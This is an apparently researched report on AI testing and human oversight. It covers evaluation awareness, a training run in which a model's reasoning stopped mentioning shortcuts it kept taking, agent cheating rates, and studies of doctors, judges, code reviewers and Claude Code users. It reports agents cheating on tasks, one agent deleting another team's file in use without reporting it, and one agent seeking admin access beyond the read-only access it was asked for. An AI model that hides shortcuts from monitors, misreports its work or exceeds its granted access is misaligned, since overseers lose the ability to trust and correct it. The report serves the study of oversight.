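The model passes the test but far exceeds the limit in use. Running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem, because it would only measure the 5 percent more precisely. Testers have to estimate the rate under both conditions, which they can't do for some dangerous tasks because there is no ordinary use to compare with.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because references to being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the results would have been unreliable.

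### When a model stops writing about its shortcuts

Many conduct tests rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but training can damage this evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

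During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose that those signs track the true number of shortcuts, and that the model took 1,000 at the start. By the end it would have taken 1,260:

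openly discussed: 888 → 801

unmentioned: 112 → 459

A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a fall of about 10 percent while the true number rose by 26 percent. Getting the direction wrong is worse for a release decision than having an imprecise estimate.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The figures do not show whether it also caused the extra shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

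A developer can protect this evidence by not applying such penalties to the reasoning, but outsiders need to know whether it did so before they trust a test that finds no misbehaviour. Testers can also check what the model did, such as which files it changed. Deployment simulation has the same weakness, because its graders read the reasoning to detect several kinds of misbehaviour. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat study, the average error for those kinds rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so the replies seem to contain much of the evidence, at least for the common misbehaviour in that study.

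### The same tests on different models

Even imperfect tests can reveal large differences between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

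The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
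| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Google's three models also differ widely, so who developed a model is a poor guide to how it behaves. A company choosing an agent for its own systems has good reason to prefer one near the top of the table.

Real tasks differ from the 25 scenarios, so the percentages are not forecasts of how often the agents will cheat at work. The ranking could also change if some models recognise the tests more often than others. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a stronger claim, that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This is plausible, but a ranking on minor tasks can't confirm it.

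### Should these tests decide a release?

Sceptics can argue that such tests are too unreliable to justify releasing a model. OpenAI's existing tests did little better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes, and models can recognise nearly all ordinary tests as tests when asked. A model's written reasoning may also show no shortcuts only because the model has stopped mentioning them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus behind many current safety practices. A developer that cites a good score may therefore make its decision to release a model seem better supported than it is.

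The opposing view is that tests are useful in combination. Developers can use difficult prompts to look for rare dangers, simulation to estimate how often common failures will happen, and monitoring after release to check those estimates. Williams and colleagues recommend using their method alongside traditional tests, and propose that developers publish their forecasts and later report how accurate they were. The public record would then show whether a company repeatedly underestimated misbehaviour.

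The case for the combined approach is stronger, but bad test results are better evidence than good ones. As Vishwarupe and colleagues explain, a model that does something dangerous in a test has proved capable of it, even if it detected the test. If a model detects a test and behaves safely, that is much weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Developers should therefore treat a bad result as a reason to delay release, but a good result is not sufficient reason to go ahead.

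Simulation followed by monitoring is a reasonable way to decide whether to release a model when the concern is common misbehaviour in ordinary chat, because errors will show up quickly and the developer can usually correct them. It is a poor way to decide when a single failure could be catastrophic, because monitoring would detect the failure only afterwards. A model with a new and dangerous ability may also have no relevant past conversations to replay. Releasing it first to a small group would produce some, but would expose that group to the risk before anyone had measured it.

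## Controlled experiments on human overseers

Every test misses some faults, and the people who use the system then have to catch them. Controlled experiments can measure how often users do so, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong or biased and can give different outputs to comparable groups.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

A team led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, which stood in for performance at work, and decided how much borrowed money to pay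 back, which stood in for reliability as a borrower.

The researchers then trained two kinds of AI system to predict these results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair system's grades, and a third saw the generic system's. The instructions warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and averaged only about €4 to €6.

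The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often, and neither had much influence on individual choices. Even when the system clearly graded one applicant higher, the professionals picked that person only about 55 percent of the time, barely more than chance. But the advice changed the overall pattern of their choices. Professionals working alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, which gave the discriminatory advice, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

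Before making any choices, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected choices to the same extent in all three groups, so even the fair system did not reduce the effect of people's own biases, and the generic system added its bias to theirs.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals relied on the systems too little (algorithm aversion) rather than too much (automation bias). Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. One probable benefit of their reluctance was that they passed on only part of the generic system's preference for men. But they were just as reluctant to follow the fair system, so the warning about discrimination had not made them more selective.

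In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on their decisions and guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clear rules for overriding, training in fairness, and regular monitoring of outcomes, including a review of overrides. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases.

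### Do people improve on the machine?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

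g = (average score together − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means people and AI together score 2.3 points lower than the comparison group.

People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The table shows how the second result varied.

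| Experiments included | Together, against the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

The loss became a clear gain when people were better at the task than the AI. Content-creation tasks also showed a gain on average, but that gain could be due to chance.

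Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with two tasks that used the same experimental design. The AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for people alone and 69 percent for the two together. It identified birds in photographs with the same accuracy, but people alone reached 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the signal detection model, such people have higher sensitivity.

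The most important experiments for oversight are those in which the AI outperformed the person, because they compare a person and AI working together against the AI alone. In these experiments, adding a person made the results worse. This situation may be common, since organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff. But the results are average scores, which usually treat all errors as equally harmful.

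The average may also depend on the period studied. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a loss again. It used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and the agents included 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

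Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some that the AI agents misread. The experiments within each analysis differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

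### Nurses and doctors given wrong answers

An average can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, measured this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient on a ten-point scale. They worked with no AI, a predicted risk of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

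The engineers judged participants by how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), they report that participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when its predictions were most misleading. Doing 100 percent worse means that participants could no longer tell emergencies from other cases, and anything beyond that means they were more worried about patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

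Without the AI, participants easily handled some of the cases it got wrong, so its prediction overrode knowledge they already had. The highlighted data did little to help, even when it contradicted the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". Morey and his colleagues want developers to test people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and poorly, and to report the results for each group separately.

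Wrong answers from a language model had a similar effect on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. About 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

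The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points.

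Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the result does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Incorrect AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Experience gives overseers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82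 and 46 percent.

### When checking increases confidence in a wrong answer

People may miss errors partly because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look for reasons why it is right. Recchia and colleagues studied this in two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Most participants knew little about these subjects. The researchers told them that the AI was usually, but not always, correct. It was right on 75 percent of the questions.

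In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after questioning OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have reached 75 percent by accepting the model's answers. Half of them had also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. Promising a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

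The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also received a list of points to check, also written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

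These results matter for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a more encouraging experiment in 2022, people working with a language model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that the participants had probably known some answers the model did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

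### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Lawmakers and employers most readily turn to training as a remedy, but the Pakistani trial does not show how much it helps. The doctors lost 14 points despite their training. Untrained doctors might have lost more, but the trial included none.

In one trial, doctors scored higher when they were shown how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three different language models. The doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (confidence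 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is about half the loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because other models may easily spot an error that a researcher planted but miss one they would have made themselves. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people the AI's confidence in its answers made no significant difference.

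Explanations had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested different formats on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but both of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

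Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only limited support to their view that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists accepted about 30 percent of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and about the same share of those that came with little or no explanation. The model was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, which may account for part of the gain, although an analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. The ranked list was clearly risky, since radiologists accepted its first answer in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where that answer was wrong. In another study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers greatly reduced the benefit of AI assistance, and more reasoning from the model did not restore it.

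Explanations may work better when people find out afterwards whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants received both explanations and feedback on results, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, but when participants received explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two. These results come from different studies, so something other than feedback may explain the gap. Feedback is hard to provide in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

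Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer is meant to protect their independent judgement. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

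The AI scored 87 percent by itself, so following it usually helped, and the trial provides little evidence about how well doctors catch its errors. But the doctor also influenced the AI, which is a problem for this remedy. When the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI answered first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide each opinion from whoever is giving the other.

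Another possible remedy is to add known errors to a reviewer's ordinary work, which could keep her alert and show her employer how many she catches. The two trials with deliberate ChatGPT errors used them only to measure performance, so they do not show whether adding errors regularly would improve it.

### How far the results apply

The AI made errors unusually often in these experiments. Some doctors received wrong advice from ChatGPT in half of their cases, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of Recchia's questions. If an AI system made errors in only 2 percent of cases, and doctors still lost 28 points on each of those cases, their average score would fall by about 0.6 points instead of 14. But a reviewer who has not seen an error for weeks may stop looking for them and miss a larger share than the doctors did.

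The tasks were also short, and mistakes had few consequences for the participants. No applicant lost a job because of the Joint Research Centre's study, and the doctors' cases were written exercises. People may take more care when a patient could die, or less when they have 200 cases to clear before the end of a shift. Paying participants more does not fully solve this problem, because Recchia's freelancers earned at least $840 each and still did no better than the AI. Studies in real workplaces can test the effects of workload, boredom and responsibility more directly.

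Experiments that give a doctor and an AI the same written case could also underestimate what the doctor contributes. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or notice that the patient looks ill, and may then know something the AI doesn't. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed texts or structured tasks instead of live conversations.

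In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person also made the final decision on each case, so the results are much stronger evidence about people in the loop than about people on the loop.

Many of the experiments used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far less capable than those of late 2026. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they do make may be harder to spot. Under the signal detection model, reviewers should become less useful as systems improve. The larger average loss in the 2026 meta-analysis is consistent with this, but the confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

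## Trials and records of human oversight at work

Most studies of human oversight in real workplaces can't separate the person's contribution from the AI's. That would require comparing an AI system that has a human overseer with the same system running alone, and few hospitals or courts would let a system decide alone for a study.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their breast scans. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software first scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also helped the radiologists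 find suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided which women to call back.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes figures on detection, false positives and workload from earlier analyses of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* brings together.

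| Outcome | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Cancers found between screenings may be ones that the readers missed. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), a medical news report, described 12 percent fewer of these cancers with AI support, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that the AI method led to no more than 20 percent more of these cancers than screening without AI. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the method met this limit.

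Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may make them easier to treat, but some might never have harmed the patient. The researchers did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI provides good evidence that screening by radiologists with AI support worked at least as well as the old practice, with much less reading for the radiologists. It does not isolate the radiologists' contribution, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone.

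The sorting step also has a weakness. In Norwegian screening records, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to only 45 percent of the scans from women whose cancer appeared between screenings. Under MASAI's rules, the other 55 percent would have gone to a single radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that screening had found, but did no better on those that appeared between screenings. Some of these cancers may not have been visible on the scans, but an upgrade can evidently improve a system on the cases people already catch without improving it on the cases they miss.

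*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study of another design, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This design worked better than conventional reading, but it doesn't save the second radiologist's time as MASAI's method does.

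### Doctors' skill after regular AI use

A doctor can correct an AI system only if she can still do the task herself, and evidence from colonoscopy suggests that regular AI use may weaken that ability. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and a higher rate lowers patients' risk of bowel cancer and death.

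In randomised trials, AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom endoscopists detected an adenoma. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites one trial with 685 patients, where this rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, and another with 1,058 patients, where it rose from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. But the review also describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they began using AI routinely. That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 examinations.

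The study compared results before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the fall, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. The endoscopists may also have become less attentive without losing any skill. According to the review, the finding is a signal that needs further testing, and nobody knows how long such an effect lasts. Even the AI's benefit is less certain outside trials. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* cites recent studies of ordinary practice that cast doubt on it.

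Budzyń's study measures how doctors perform without AI, not how well they oversee it. A fall in unaided skill would matter most when the software overlooks a growth or stops working. A hospital could check for such a fall by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking the results. If AI does find more growths, though, the patients examined without it would be more likely to have one missed.

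### Judges who override bail recommendations

Many American judges see an algorithm's recommendation when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 such cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm used facts such as age and prior arrests to estimate the risk that a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest. Judges could override its recommendation for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

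It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody sees what a detained person would have done if released. This is the missing-outcome problem. Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them go on to commit misconduct. The algorithm would also release 800, but only 700 of them are the same people. Those 700 account for 90 cases of misconduct, so the 100 people whom only the judge released account for the other 30. The algorithm would have released a different 100, whom the judge kept in jail. If x of them would have committed misconduct, the two rates are:

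judge: (90 + 30) / 800 = 15%

algorithm: (90 + x) / 800

The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 11.25 percent (x = 0) to 23.75 percent (x = 100). The judge did better than the algorithm if x is above 30 and worse if below, but the court's records do not contain x. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant in real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

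The researchers narrowed the range by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges almost at random. Judges on similar shifts therefore see similar defendants, but some release many more than others do. Among defendants below a given risk score, the researchers tracked how misconduct changed from the strictest judges to the most lenient, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimate of misconduct for the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone did not make a judge look worse.

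On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

This study comes much closer than MASAI to isolating the human contribution, because it compares judges who see the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone. It relies on extending a trend beyond the data, though the results held up under several other methods. It also covers only part of what matters in a bail decision. A new arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, and the study doesn't measure the harms of detention, such as losing a job while in jail.

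### Why some judges did better

The better and worse judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

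Few judges had much chance to learn anything useful for themselves. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and took place by video. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Some of the poor results may therefore come from how the court ran its hearings, and judges with more time might do better.

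The judges' problems with overriding algorithms also arise in hiring. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse employees on average.

A recommendation can also influence people who are free to ignore it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm advised it.

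Public scrutiny may not make judges use algorithmic advice more carefully. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and that they went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public.

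In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave a judge a risk score in some cases and withheld it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* reports that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. This comparison isolates the effect of showing a judge the score, but it doesn't show whether the judge improves on the score. A later analysis of the same trial, by a team that included Imai, examined that question and found that the algorithm's recommendations alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge. Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for the typical judge. The courts, algorithms and statistical methods all differed, so neither result can be generalised to all bail decisions.

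### Call screeners who resisted faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence about catching errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about suspected abuse or neglect, see a computer-generated risk score, and decide whether someone should investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault that had caused the software to display wrong scores for some calls. They worked out the correct scores and checked how the staff had responded.

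Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they could notice when a score didn't fit the other information they had about the family, including what the caller had told them.

The fault worked like an accidental experiment, so the study gives good evidence that people responded to the errors themselves. It can't show that children were safer as a result. The missing-outcome problem applies here too, because the agency may never learn whether a child was in danger if nobody investigates the call.

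### Code review when output doubles

Software companies have long used a form of human oversight in which a colleague reads each proposed code change before it takes effect. AI now writes many of these changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2. The share of changes later reverted did not rise.

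The number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. As human review declined, the share reviewed by automated reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The number of unreviewed changes has grown faster than their share of the total, because the company now handles about 310 changes in the time it took to handle 100 before the push. Out of those 100, people commented on about 39 and never looked at 11. Out of the 310, they comment on about 65, but the number that no person reviews has risen roughly ninefold, to about 99.

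The study gives much better evidence about output than about safety. The revert rate could have stayed steady even if human review had been catching many faults, because the automated reviewers may have caught the same ones, and a company reverts a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss many defects and do not measure whether code is becoming harder to maintain. The study also did not randomly assign changes to human or automated review, so it can't isolate what the human reviewers contributed.

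Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of AI-written changes by 400 people working on public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. They also wrote 22 percent fewer comments on the code. The changes stayed about the same size.

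Approval rates may have risen because the AI's code got better, and Yu and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers who had learned that an agent was reliable might reasonably do the same. Approval rates fell for 28 percent of reviewers. The overall rise seems specific to AI-written code, since a follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found no clear trend in approvals of human-written changes in the same projects over the same months.

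People do not necessarily give AI-written code less attention than other code in the same project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 public code collections from organisations that develop AI. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. At He's company, too, AI-written changes were about as likely to be reviewed by a person as other changes by the same author in the same month. Review there fell as the overall volume of work rose, for human-written as well as AI-written code.

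### Approving and interrupting coding agents

A person using a coding agent can oversee its work before the code reaches a reviewer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user's permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users move away from approving each action as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

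Anthropic interprets this as people changing from approving every step (in the loop) to watching for trouble (on the loop). The interruptions show that users are paying attention at least some of the time, but not that they stop the actions that matter. An experienced user may interrupt just to change the instructions.

Users who are asked for permission approve 97 percent of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is not a fault in itself, but the company suspects that many users approve without reading. This fits its controlled test, in which paid testers caught only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands. Claude Code users reject Claude's proposed plans more often, 39 percent of the time.

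In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans so that users are no longer asked to approve an agent's actions. A separate program now checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so they may have used the two for different kinds of task. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without stopping. The figures support the change, but they would be more convincing if an outside assessor had assigned the modes at random.

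### Can people still review work at this volume?

To keep up the old rate, people at the company that He and colleagues studied would have had to comment on nearly twice as many changes as they did. That is a lot of extra work, but a company that has doubled its output with AI could use some of the gain for review. This company instead began to approve some changes automatically. But if output keeps doubling, companies will not realistically be able to employ enough reviewers to read every change as a safeguard.

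People can then concentrate on larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 percent of those on how to do it, and each instruction led to about ten agent actions. Reviewing one plan takes far less time than reviewing ten actions, and the 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people do think about plans.

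A sound plan can go wrong when an AI agent carries it out. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped the attempt, which a person who had approved the plan and then stopped watching would have missed.

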